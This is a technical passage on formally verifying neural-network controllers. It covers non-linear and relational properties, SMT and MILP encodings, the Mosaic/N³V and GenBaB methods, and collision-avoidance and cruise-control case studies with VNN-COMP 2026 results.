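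The system also processes the network's scores before it issues an advisory to the ownship. In the design of Julian and colleagues, the system evaluates several possible intruder positions, because sensor readings are uncertain, and computes a weighted sum of each advisory's scores. It also adjusts the scores with penalties, for instance to make it less likely to end a strong turn too early. The advisory with the best score for one exact input may therefore not be the one the system issues. One could state a property of the combined scores, but the query would need a copy of the network for each position.

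Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise and found that the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 in 10,000 with their final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table. Because near mid-air collisions occur even with the table, proving that a network agrees with it would not prove safety. The simulations cover the whole control loop for a sample of encounters, whereas the ten properties cover a single step for every input in their regions.

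Ideally, one would prove that no sequence of advisories from any permitted starting position leads to a near mid-air collision. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak considered this proof beyond the reach of verification tools, even for an intruder that flies straight. The property is also harder to state because it involves nonlinear functions. The turning aircraft's new position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, and converting positions back into the network's inputs takes a square root and an arctangent.

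## What happens when a property is non-linear?

All ten ACAS Xu properties have linear atoms, but many physical requirements do not. A car's braking distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Neither linear real arithmetic nor MILP can state such conditions exactly. A user has to choose a more expressive formalism or replace the condition with a linear approximation.

### Non-linear networks and non-linear conditions

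A query can be non-linear because of the network or because of the property. If the network contains smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, even a property as simple as "the output is at most 1500" involves non-linear functions, and the verifier has to approximate each unit. If a ReLU network has to satisfy a non-linear condition on its inputs and outputs, the network's encoding stays exact and only a few atoms need special treatment.

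Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v from distance d, and its brakes reduce its speed by b metres per second every second. The car stops in time if

v² ≤ 2bd.

A vehicle travelling at v = 20 m/s and braking at b = 5 m/s² needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop, so it can stop within distance d if v² ≤ 2bd. If b is constant, v² is the only non-linear term. If b varies with the road surface, b·d is also non-linear. With b fixed at 5, the square causes difficulty only when speed and distance both vary. If d is fixed at 40 metres, the condition becomes −20 ≤ v ≤ 20, which is linear.

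The second example concerns aircraft separation. The ACAS Xu networks receive the intruder's distance ρ and direction θ. Measured along the ownship's heading, the intruder is ρ·cos θ ahead, so "at least 500 feet ahead" means

ρ·cos θ ≥ 500.

This atom contains both a cosine and a product. Introducing the variables c = cos θ and w = ρ·c separates them, and the atom itself becomes w ≥ 500.

The query would not need the cosine function if the network took c = cos θ and s = sin θ as inputs instead of the angle θ, because the polynomial equation c² + s² = 1 describes all possible directions. But the ACAS Xu networks are piecewise linear in θ, so the query has to relate θ to cos θ, and no polynomial equation can do that.

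### Polynomial arithmetic in SMT

SMT has a theory of non-linear real arithmetic whose atoms compare polynomials, so v² ≤ 2bd is an atom. Alfred Tarski proved that this theory is decidable, which means an algorithm can determine whether any given formula in it is true, even one with quantifiers.

The standard algorithm is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD). In the simplest case, with one variable, CAD decides whether some x satisfies x² > 2 ∧ x < 1 by finding the roots of x² − 2 and x − 1, which are −√2, 1 and √2. These three points split the line into four intervals. Neither polynomial changes sign within an interval, so CAD only needs to test the three points and one number from each interval. The number −2 satisfies both inequalities, so the formula is satisfiable.

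With several variables, CAD eliminates them one at a time. Each step produces new polynomials that mark where the roots of the old ones appear, vanish or cross. The number of polynomials and their degree can both roughly square at every step, and repeated squaring gives doubly exponential growth. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, put the cost for V variables at the order of 2 to the power 2^V. For five variables that is about four billion, and for ten it is a number with 309 digits. (Algorithms with better worst-case bounds exist for quantifier-free formulas, but SMT solvers mostly build on CAD.)

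A direct encoding of a network adds at least one variable per ReLU, which makes this bound too large to be practical. Teuber and colleagues tested six solvers on a polynomial safety query about a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs, in an unsafe and a retrained version. None of the solvers could decide it, although the formalism can state the property exactly and the problem is decidable. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT reached the 12-hour time limit on both versions. Mathematica ran out of memory, while Z3 and a variant called Z3++ returned "unknown" after 8 to 43 minutes.

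### Trigonometry and answers up to a tolerance

If formulas can use the sine function without restriction, satisfiability becomes undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer, and a formula can define π as the number between 3 and 4 whose sine is 0. Formulas can therefore express that a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has one.

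This argument relies on the sine having infinitely many zeros, so it does not apply to an angle limited to one full turn, as in ACAS Xu. Even then, CAD can't process an atom that contains both θ and cos θ. The same limit affects smooth activations. Teuber and colleagues note that polynomial properties are decidable for networks whose pieces are all polynomials. This includes ReLU networks but not sigmoid networks, because the sigmoid contains an exponential.

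The SMT solver dReal accepts sines, cosines and exponentials by giving up exact answers. The user supplies bounds for every variable and a small positive tolerance δ. An atom f > 0 or f ≥ 0 has the weakened version f ≥ −δ. The solver then returns one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the weakened formula has a solution.

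dReal divides the allowed values into boxes and computes the range of each atom over each box. It discards any box in which some atom can't hold. If no box is left, the formula is unsatisfiable. If a remaining box is so small that its points satisfy the weakened formula, the answer is δ-satisfiable.

The two answers can both be correct for the same query. When b = 5, the query for the braking property is v² − 10d > 0. Suppose the largest value that v² − 10d can reach is −0.0005, so the property holds. With δ = 0.001, the weakened query v² − 10d ≥ −0.001 still has solutions, so the solver may return either answer. With δ = 0.0001, the weakened query has no solution, and only "unsatisfiable" is correct. If the largest value is exactly 0, the property still holds, but the weakened query has a solution for every δ, so the solver may never prove the property.

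An "unsatisfiable" answer is therefore a proof, but a "δ-satisfiable" answer does not establish a counterexample. The values dReal finds may not even match a real run of the network, because the tolerance also applies to the equations that encode the layers. One can run the network on the input that dReal found and test the original condition. If the outputs violate it, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise, the question is still open, and one can try again with a smaller δ. The choice of δ also depends on units, because 0.001 is tiny for a squared speed but may be significant for an angle in radians.

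### Linear pieces in MILP

A MILP encoding can approximate v² with straight lines. Between v = 20 and v = 30, the chord of the curve is 50v − 600. It exceeds v² by (v − 20)(30 − v). This error is largest at v = 25, where the chord gives 650 and v² is 625, a difference of 25.

Every interval of width 10 has the same maximum error, because the error of a chord on v² depends only on the distances from v to the two ends. The maximum is a quarter of the squared width, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. With b = 5, an error of 25 in v² amounts to 2.5 metres of braking distance. To reduce this to 2.5 centimetres, the intervals have to be 1 metre per second wide, so speeds up to 40 metres per second need 40 pieces. The MILP needs binary variables to select the piece, either one per piece or as few as six if their values encode the piece's number in binary.

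Chords lie above the curve, and tangents, such as 40v − 400 at v = 20, lie below it. Tangents don't need binary variables, because a variable w that is at least v² is also at least every tangent, and a MILP can impose all of these limits together. Whether binary variables are needed therefore depends on the direction of the inequality. With b constant, v² ≤ 2bd describes a convex region, which tangents alone can approximate as closely as needed. The negation, v² > 2bd, describes a non-convex region and needs chords with binary variables. The braking condition therefore needs binary variables as a postcondition, which enters the query negated, but not as a precondition, which enters it unchanged.

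For a product of two variables, the usual approximation is the McCormick envelope. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x·y, x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y) are all non-negative. Multiplying these out and writing w for x·y gives

```
w ≥ 0
w ≤ x
w ≤ y
w ≥ x + y − 1
```

These constraints are exact when x and y are binary, but when both lie strictly between 0 and 1, they also allow values of w other than the product. For example, at x = y = 0.5 they allow any w from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. Over a rectangular domain for x and y, the maximum error is a quarter of the rectangle's width times its height.

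When the approximation is applied to ρ·c over the full ACAS Xu ranges, with ρ from 0 to 60,760 feet and c from −1 to 1, its error can be as large as 30,380 feet. That is too large for reasoning about a separation of 500 feet. In the input region of property 3, however, ρ lies between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and θ is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. The cosine is then at least 0.998, so ρ·cos θ is at most 3.3 feet below ρ, and two linear inequalities are accurate enough without any binary variables.

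### Which way the error may go

An approximate query can prove a property only if it keeps every solution of the exact query. Extra solutions cause only false alarms, as with the sigmoid encoding.

Take b = 5 again, and suppose the postcondition is that the car stops in time, so the query contains v² > 10d. At v = 25 and d = 63, the car stops with half a metre to spare, but replacing v² with the chord gives 650 > 630, which is a false violation. False violations are a nuisance, but they can't invalidate a proof. Replacing v² with the tangent at 20, however, can miss a real violation. At v = 25 and d = 61, the car hits the obstacle, but the tangent gives 600, which is less than 610.

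In a precondition, the roles of the chord and the tangent are reversed. Suppose the property covers only states from which the car can still stop, so the query contains v² ≤ 10d. The chord would exclude the allowed input v = 25, d = 63, and a "proof" would not cover it, with no warning, whereas the tangent keeps this input.

| Role of v² ≤ 2bd | Form in the query | Replacement for v² in a proof | Replacement for v² that gives only genuine counterexamples |
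|---|---|---|---|
| precondition | v² ≤ 2bd | never above v², such as a tangent | never below v², such as a chord |
| postcondition | v² > 2bd | never below v², such as a chord | never above v², such as a tangent |

If v² appears in both roles, setting a single variable w equal to the chord is unsound for one of them. The safe option is to let w take any value between the tangents and the chord.

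Sometimes an approximation has no known direction of error. Ladner and colleagues describe LSNC-ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark about the stability of a quadrotor controller. Its designers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate the quadrotor's equations of motion, which makes the entire problem piecewise linear. This approximation may be wrong in either direction, so a proof that uses it applies to the original equations only if the query also includes a bound on the approximation error.

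### Solvers that refine the approximation

If the pieces of the approximation are fixed, the user has to decide in advance where it should be accurate. Solvers for mixed-integer quadratic and mixed-integer non-linear programs instead refine the approximation during the search, using spatial branch and bound. This method splits the ranges of continuous variables as well as integer ones and computes a tighter envelope for each part.

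Suppose the task is to maximise x·y where y = 1 − x and x lies between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.25, but the McCormick envelope allows 0.5. If the solver splits the range at x = 0.5, then in the left half x is at most 0.5 and y is at least 0.5. The envelope for this half includes

w ≤ 0.5x + 0.5y − 0.25 = 0.25,

and the right half gives the same limit by symmetry. One split has proved the exact maximum. The position matters, though: a split at x = 0.9 would only have lowered the upper bound from 0.5 to 0.45.

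Gurobi and SCIP accept non-convex quadratic constraints, which cover both v² and ρ·c. SCIP and recent versions of Gurobi also accept functions such as sine and cosine. A user can therefore state both example conditions directly. Gurobi can also replace a function with a piecewise-linear approximation, and one of its settings determines whether the approximation lies below the function, lies above it, or passes through points on it. For verification, the user has to choose the side that keeps the proof sound.

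These solvers search globally, so their upper bounds are valid for every input, up to the small numerical tolerance they use to check constraints. A local optimiser, which improves one starting point step by step, may find a violation faster, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds.

Splitting continuous ranges also works with bound propagation, which passes guaranteed ranges through the network layer by layer. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for this called GenBaB. The obvious place to split a ReLU is at 0, because it is linear on both sides. A sigmoid or a sine is still curved after any split, so the verifier has to decide where to split as well as which unit to split.

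GenBaB chooses which unit to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the result. The estimate takes little compute because it reuses linear bounds. GenBaB chooses where to split using a lookup table of branching points that it optimises before verification starts. The difference between splitting at 0.5 and at 0.9 in the product example shows why optimising the points in advance is worthwhile.

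GenBaB accepts general computation graphs, so the non-linear part doesn't have to be an activation. One can append 2bd − v² to the network as an extra output and check whether it is always at least 0. The verifier then treats the non-linear condition like any other non-linearity in the network. Shi and colleagues apply the framework in this broader way to the optimal operation of power grids.

The guarantee is weaker than for ReLU networks, where finitely many splits make everything linear. With curved functions, more splits tighten the bounds but may never make them exact. A property that holds with some margin can be proved with enough splits, but one that holds with equality somewhere may never be decided.

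### Splitting a polynomial query into linear ones

Teuber and colleagues avoid this weakness for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions. Their method, Mosaic, is sound and complete. It passes linear queries to an existing verifier and uses an SMT solver only for the polynomials that remain.

First, Mosaic adds linear approximations to the formula. Take the cruise-control condition p ≥ v²/(2B), where p is the gap to the car in front, v the relative speed and B the strongest braking. For v between 0 and 100, a stricter linear condition is

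(v > 50 ∧ p ≥ 100²/(2B)) ∨ (v ≤ 50 ∧ p ≥ 50²/(2B)).

With B = 100, the strict condition requires a gap of 50 at speeds above 50 and a gap of 12.5 otherwise. At v = 60, the exact condition requires only 18. Since the strict condition implies the exact one, Mosaic can add "strict implies exact" to the formula without changing its solutions. It also adds "exact implies loose" for a condition that is too permissive. The original polynomial stays in the formula.

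Next, Mosaic divides the input space into regions that don't overlap and collects the forbidden outputs for each region in one disjunction. Ordinary DPLL(T) would create a separate query for every combination of an input region and an output region. A linear verifier that computes all reachable outputs would then repeat the same computation for every query that shares an input region. In an illustration by Teuber and colleagues, seven forbidden combinations share three input regions, so Mosaic calls the linear verifier three times instead of seven.

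The linear verifier then receives each query without its polynomial atoms. Leaving out part of a conjunction can only add solutions, so if the verifier finds none, the region is safe. Otherwise it lists every part of the region in which the simplified query has a solution. The implementation, N³V, uses the verifier nnenum for this step.

Finally, an SMT solver checks the exact polynomials on each part in the list. All ReLUs have fixed phases there, so the network reduces to a linear function of its inputs, and the SMT formula needs only those inputs as variables. The formula for cruise control has two variables, while one for the whole network would need hundreds. If the formula has no solution, the violation was an artefact of the approximation and Mosaic discards it. The procedure always finishes because there are finitely many phase combinations.

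For a query with M atoms and a network with I inputs and N ReLUs, the worst-case complexity of a direct CAD encoding is doubly exponential in N + I. Mosaic's worst-case complexity is doubly exponential only in I and singly exponential in M and N.

Mosaic also limits the number of queries that the formula's Boolean structure produces. In the cruise-control query, about 2,400 conjunctions of linear atoms are consistent with the formula's "and", "or" and "not", and Mosaic produces 20 queries. For the largest collision-avoidance query, it reduces 39 trillion conjunctions to 19,000 queries. The 39 trillion is an upper bound on the number a simple expansion would generate, since most of these conjunctions contain atoms that contradict each other arithmetically, and a rewriting program might merge others.

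### From one decision to an unlimited journey

Teuber and colleagues use these polynomial properties to prove safety over time, which the ten ACAS Xu properties can't establish. They start with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions a controller may take in each state. The envelope must first be proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations. The envelope leaves the controller some freedom, so the network can still optimise comfort or energy use.

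The cruise-control proof relies on the condition

p > 0 ∧ 2Bp ≥ v²,

which means that full braking would still prevent a collision. Any action that the envelope permits keeps this condition true until the next decision. It is therefore enough to verify a property of a single network run: in every state that satisfies the condition, the network chooses a permitted action. By induction, the car never crashes, however long the journey.

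The definition of a permitted action contains polynomials too. For most accelerations a, it includes the requirement

p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B),

where T is the longest time between decisions. The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the distance needed to brake from the new speed. Expanding the square gives the product v·a of an input and an output.

N³V analysed cruise-control networks with 128 and 256 ReLUs in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. It found the larger network unsafe on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, N³V proved it safe except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake could take over. The proof assumes that the car in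 front drives at a constant speed.

Linear approximations shortened the analysis, but finer ones didn't always help. On the larger network, N³V took 228 seconds without approximating the polynomials and discarded 5,658 false violations. The coarsest approximation reduced these to 87 seconds and 1,889 false violations. The next finer setting took 300 seconds.

Tools that simulate the loop of network and car with guaranteed bounds did far worse on this task. Of four such tools, only NNV proved anything, taking 711 seconds to show that the car is safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states. N³V took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for journeys of any length from all states outside the small exception. But the comparison favours N³V, because it starts from an envelope already proved safe, while the other tools have to analyse the car's motion themselves.

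The second case study covers vertical collision avoidance, where the advisories tell a pilot to climb or descend. Its networks are different from those in ACAS Xu, and each has 270 ReLUs and nine possible advisories. Vertical motion at constant acceleration follows a quadratic formula, so polynomial conditions are enough. Horizontal turns would again require sine and cosine, and Teuber and colleagues leave non-polynomial conditions to future work.

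The analysis covered eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", for intruders in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and proving this took about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. Each had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions, and N³V took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list them all. In one case, a climb advisory was followed by a descend advisory, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

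One of the two proofs, for "do not climb", needed the exact SMT check. The linear approximations alone produced false violations, which would have left the property undecided. Both proofs ignore "clear of conflict" advisories and cover only states in which the envelope's safety condition holds. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found violations for these two networks as well.

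In a third case study, a controller steers an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. In testing, the airship flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, because some rare sequences of gusts would lead to a collision. The SMT solver had only four seconds per region. It confirmed that 72 regions were unsafe by finding concrete counterexamples, but others remained only potentially unsafe, so the method was no longer complete in practice with this time limit.

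### Non-linear cruise control at VNN-COMP 2026

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues could still write that off-the-shelf verifiers accept only linear conditions. The VNN-LIB 2.0 format of Roy and colleagues allows products of variables, though not sines or cosines. The 2026 competition also included a benchmark called "adaptive cruise control non-linear", with 50 instances. It belonged to the extended track, which contains the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the regular one. Ladner and colleagues list results for five verifiers:

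| Verifier | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 1 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 31 |

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that placed first, includes GenBaB. The verifier's result suggests that bound propagation with branching can now settle queries of this kind without a separate SMT step. But the competition report does not describe the benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the non-linear conditions and how much from the networks.

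The verifiers' results also contradict each other. Since α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances and refuted only 16 properties, Vibecheck and PyRAT must each have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved. None of the three received a penalty, probably because of the competition's tolerance rule. If a counterexample satisfies the input constraints exactly but misses an output constraint by at most 0.0001, the verifier gets full points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against a competitor's proof. Like a δ-satisfiable answer from dReal, such a counterexample shows only that a slightly weakened query can be satisfied, so the original property may still be true.

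## How are comparisons between runs stated?

The braking condition contains a square, but it still concerns one run of the network. Other requirements compare runs. A network that estimates braking distance, for example, should never return a shorter distance for a higher speed. Three such relational properties come up often:

- A network f is monotone if a larger input never gives a smaller output: x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). With several inputs, the property usually raises one of them and keeps the others equal.
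- f is globally robust if close inputs always give close outputs: |x − x′| ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.
- Two networks f and g are equivalent up to a tolerance ε if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every allowed input x.

No single run can refute any of these properties. For example, if the toy network outputs y2 = 1 at x = 1, a network that outputs 1 for every input would produce the same run, and that network is monotone and perfectly robust. A counterexample to monotonicity consists of two runs of the same network, while a counterexample to equivalence consists of one run of each network.

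Local robustness also compares the network's outputs on two inputs, but one input is a fixed image whose output is a known constant. The solver searches only over the other input, so the earlier robustness queries needed only one copy of the network.

### Two copies with linked inputs

To search over pairs of runs, one writes the network's constraints twice, with separate variables for each copy, and adds constraints that link the copies. The toy output y2 = max(0, x) is monotone, and the query for a violation is:

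```
  −2 ≤ x  ∧  x ≤ x′  ∧  x′ ≤ 2
∧ ((x > 0  ∧ h1 = x)   ∨ (x ≤ 0  ∧ h1 = 0))
∧ ((x′ > 0 ∧ h1′ = x′) ∨ (x′ ≤ 0 ∧ h1′ = 0))
∧ y2 = h1  ∧  y2′ = h1′
∧ y2 > y2′
```

The link is x ≤ x′. If both units are active, the last line becomes x > x′, which contradicts the link. If only the first is active, then x > 0 ≥ x′, which also contradicts the link. In the other two cases, y2 is 0 and y2′ cannot be negative, so the last line is false. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, so y2 is monotone.

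The MILP maximises the difference between the outputs:

```
maximise    h1 − h1′
subject to  −2 ≤ x,   x ≤ x′,   x′ ≤ 2
            h1 ≥ 0,    h1 ≥ x,     h1 ≤ 2a,     h1 ≤ x + 2(1 − a)
            h1′ ≥ 0,   h1′ ≥ x′,   h1′ ≤ 2a′,   h1′ ≤ x′ + 2(1 − a′)
```

The true maximum is 0, but the first linear program returns 1, at x = x′ = 0, because the relaxation lets h1 rise to 1 while h1′ stays at 0. Branching on a gives 0 in both cases, so the proof takes three linear programs. The solver need not branch on a′, because the objective pushes h1′ down and the two lower limits stop it at the correct value. In a deeper network, the same unit can raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so both copies generally need their binary variables.

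The unit h2 has no effect on y2, so the query leaves it out. A single copy of the network then has two phase combinations, and two copies have four. With h2 included, a single copy has 2² = 4 combinations and two copies have 2⁴ = 16. Copying a network always squares the number of combinations, so for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, the number rises from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰.

### Equivalence and global robustness

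Equivalence queries need one copy of each network and a shared input. The function g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − x also computes |x|, with one ReLU instead of two, so one might want to replace the toy network's y1 with it. The query contains three ReLUs and ends with

(y1 − g > ε) ∨ (g − y1 > ε).

In MILP, one can maximise each difference separately. Both maxima are 0, so the two networks agree exactly.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) also describes top-k equivalence, which compares the predicted classes instead of the numerical outputs. Suppose two ACAS Xu networks must give the same advisory, where each network chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The property is violated if one advisory has the lowest score in the first network and a different advisory has a lower score than it in the second. With five advisories,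 there are 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs, so the query on the outputs is a disjunction of 20 conjunctions.

If global robustness required all close inputs to receive the same label, any classifier that uses two labels on a connected set of inputs would fail, because some close inputs always lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the labels. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker property, confidence-based robustness, which tolerates changes of label near that boundary. The condition is linear if "confident" means that the winning score leads every other score by at least 0.5, but non-linear if it refers to a probability that the network computes with exponentials.

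SMT and MILP can both state all of these properties exactly on bounded inputs if the links are linear. Equal inputs, ordered inputs and a limit on the change in each coordinate are linear. A limit on the Euclidean distance between x and x′ is quadratic but convex, so tangents can approximate it without binary variables.

A verifier that accepts only one network can still check a relational property if the user merges two copies of the network into one. The merged network takes x and the difference d = x′ − x as inputs, computes x + d in its first layer, runs both copies and subtracts their outputs. Monotonicity then becomes a bound on the output of a single run, with d ≥ 0 as the precondition. Roy and colleagues object to this workaround because solvers can't share bounds between the copies, and because the merged file isn't the one that runs in deployment.

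### Bounds on the difference between copies

Duplicated ReLUs make verification harder, and so does a larger input region. A local robustness query covers a small neighbourhood, where many ReLUs are stable, whereas a global property covers the entire input range, where far fewer are. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give global robustness as an example of a property that can produce too many branches even for branch and bound.

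One can avoid much of this branching by bounding the difference between corresponding units as well as the units themselves. Let z and z′ be the inputs of the same ReLU in the two copies, and suppose z′ − z lies between l and u. A ReLU never reverses a difference and never enlarges it, so

min(l, 0) ≤ max(0, z′) − max(0, z) ≤ max(u, 0).

Subtracting one copy's weighted sum from the other's cancels the constants, which are the same in both, and leaves the weights multiplied by the input differences. Bounds on the input difference can therefore pass through the network layer by layer, like ordinary bounds.

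For monotonicity of y2, the input difference x′ − x is at least 0, so h1′ − h1 is at least 0. Adding the constraint on h1′ − h1 alone proves the property without branching.

Global robustness of y1 shows how much the method can gain. If x and x′ differ by at most 0.1, the true outputs also differ by at most 0.1, since y1 = |x|. The table compares the upper bounds that different methods give on |y1′ − y1|:

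| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| interval arithmetic on each copy separately | 4 |
| linear relaxation of both copies | 2 |
| the same relaxation with difference bounds | 0.2 |
| difference bounds, with x′ ≥ x and x′ ≤ x as separate cases | 0.1 |

The third bound is twice the true value because it allows h1 and h2 to rise together. But if x′ ≥ x, h1 can only rise and h2 can only fall, so splitting on the order of the inputs makes the bound exact. This takes two cases instead of 16 phase combinations.

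The method also works for two networks with the same architecture and slightly different weights, such as a network and a copy with rounded weights. The difference between two weighted sums then has an extra term, the change in the weights times the unit's value, which is small if the weights have barely changed. If the weights are unrelated, there is little reason to expect corresponding units to have similar values, and the bounds help much less.

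Some verifiers track such relations with zonotopes, which represent every value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If x = 2e₁ and x′ = 2e₁ + 0.1e₂, then x′ − x = 0.1e₂ because the 2e₁ terms cancel. Separate intervals for x and x′ would lose this information. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers say relational zonotopes let the tool handle relations between inputs and between networks.

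### Control over several steps

A controller runs repeatedly, and each action affects the next input. One can state a property of several steps by chaining copies of the network, with the system's dynamics as the links. Suppose the toy network controls a system whose state changes by

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5·y1(xₜ),

that the system starts between −1 and 2, and that it must stay between −2 and 2. With uₜ for the output y1 at step t, the query for two steps is:

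```
  −1 ≤ x0  ∧  x0 ≤ 2
∧ NETWORK(x0, u0)  ∧  x1 = x0 − 0.5·u0
∧ NETWORK(x1, u1)  ∧  x2 = x1 − 0.5·u1
∧ (x1 < −2  ∨  x1 > 2  ∨  x2 < −2  ∨  x2 > 2)
```

Starting from −1, the state moves to −1.5 and then to −2.25, so the property is false. A one-step query would have found no violation, because x1 always lies between −1.5 and 1.

The same constraints work in MILP, but each copy needs its own bounds. Interval arithmetic gives x1 a range of −2.5 to 2, which is wider than the true range, and this loosens the bounds for x2 as well. Long chains therefore tend to have large big-M constants and weak relaxations in their later steps.

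In ACAS Xu, the advisory also determines which network runs next, as Sheikhi and Bak describe. For ten seconds of flight at equal altitude with a known previous advisory, a single query must include one network for the first second and all five candidates for each of the other nine, which makes 46 networks with 13,800 ReLUs. Writing a separate query for each sequence of advisories reduces each query to ten networks with 3,000 ReLUs, but requires 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 queries.

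Whether a MILP can state the chain exactly depends on the links. In the cruise-control example, the gap after a time step T is p + vT + aT²/2, which is linear in the gap p, the relative speed v and the acceleration a if T is constant. Vertical collision avoidance can be linear for the same reason. The forum post *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, by ttj, describes VerticalCAS, which issues one climb-rate advisory per second. If each step lasts one second and each advisory has a fixed acceleration, the new height is a linear function of the old height and climb rate.

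For the horizontal turns of ACAS Xu, the MILP encoding cannot link one copy to the next exactly, because the next ρ and θ depend on a square root and an arctangent that no rational MILP can describe exactly. Piecewise-linear approximations can replace these functions, but the errors accumulate. On the negative side of the toy system, each step multiplies the state by 1.5, so an error of 0.01 per step can grow to about 1.13 after ten steps. SMT can express the links exactly in a theory with trigonometric functions, but such theories allow only weaker answers.

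A chain also covers only as many steps as it has copies. To cover any number of steps, one can look for an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves. The braking condition in the cruise-control proof is an example. In the toy system, the states between 0 and 2 form an invariant, and a query with a single network copy proves this.

If another network defines the invariant, the query has to evaluate that network at two successive states. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 contains properties of this type. A network called a safety certificate marks some states as safe, and the verifier has to check whether marked states satisfy the safety constraint and lead only to marked states. Each network file includes the dynamics and the controller. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six.

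### "For every state there is a safe action"

All the queries so far look for values that satisfy a condition, whether these values belong to one run or to fifty. Some requirements mix "for every" with "there is". Suppose a state x lies between −2 and 2, an action u between −0.4 and 0.4 moves it to x + u, and the result is safe if the toy network gives y1 ≤ 1.5 there. The requirement that every state has a safe action is

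∀x (−2 ≤ x ≤ 2 ⇒ ∃u (−0.4 ≤ u ≤ 0.4 ∧ y1(x + u) ≤ 1.5)).

The negation of "every state has a safe action" is "some state has no safe action". To establish the negation, a solver has to find a state and prove that every action there is unsafe.

Linear real arithmetic with quantifiers can state the formula and is decidable. Fourier–Motzkin elimination can remove the variable u. Since y1 is the absolute value of x + u, that sum must lie between −1.5 and 1.5. So u must be at least −0.4 and −1.5 − x, and at most 0.4 and 1.5 − x. Such a u exists exactly when each lower bound is at most each upper bound, which simplifies to −1.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.9. So x = 2 is a counterexample. In a real network, the solver may have to repeat this elimination for a huge number of phase combinations.

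A single MILP in its usual form is not enough to check whether every state has a safe action. With the constraint y1(x + u) > 1.5, it may return x = 1.8 and u = 0, which is a false alarm because u = −0.4 would be safe in the same state. With the constraint y1(x + u) ≤ 1.5, a solution shows only that at least one state has a safe action.

What the problem needs is one optimisation inside another, known as bilevel optimisation:

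```
maximise over −2 ≤ x ≤ 2:
    the minimum of y1(x + u) over −0.4 ≤ u ≤ 0.4
```

The result is 1.6, which exceeds 1.5, so the property fails. In this example, the inner problem is a linear program, so one can replace it with constraints that hold only at its optimum. This replacement isn't generally possible if the inner problem contains binary variables for ReLUs. In principle, a MILP could describe the states without a safe action, apart from their exact boundary, but constructing it requires eliminating u first, and the result may be exponentially larger.

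The other option is to solve ordinary queries repeatedly while building up a list of actions. One query looks for a state in which every listed action is unsafe. If it finds one, a second query looks for a safe action in that state and adds it to the list. Suppose the actions now range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the list starts with u = 0:

| Actions on the list | State where all of them fail | Safe action there |
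|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0, −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 0, −0.5, 0.5 | none | |

The procedure proves the property after five queries, and three actions are enough for all states. Each new action adds another copy of the network to the state query. The procedure may run forever. For instance, if the only safe action in state x is −x, each listed action covers only one state.

The difficulty disappears when there are finitely many actions. In ACAS Xu, "there is a safe advisory" is an "or" over five advisories, so its negation is that all five are unsafe. Both SMT and MILP can express this as an ordinary query if the safety condition is piecewise linear. If a controller already exists, one can instead prove that its action is always safe. This implies that a safe action always exists, but a failed proof doesn't imply that there is none.

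### What current verifiers support

Most neural network verifiers were designed for a narrower problem, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe as a single "for every" over the inputs of one network. The original VNN-LIB format could refer to only one network. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, but Roy and colleagues keep its assertions free of quantifiers, so a query cannot contain "for every state there is a safe action".

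Higher-level specification languages can express more. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, CAISAR handles specifications with several networks, and Vehicle includes quantifiers as a basic construct. Both still rely on existing verifiers for the solving, so alternating quantifiers require repeated queries or a general-purpose SMT solver.

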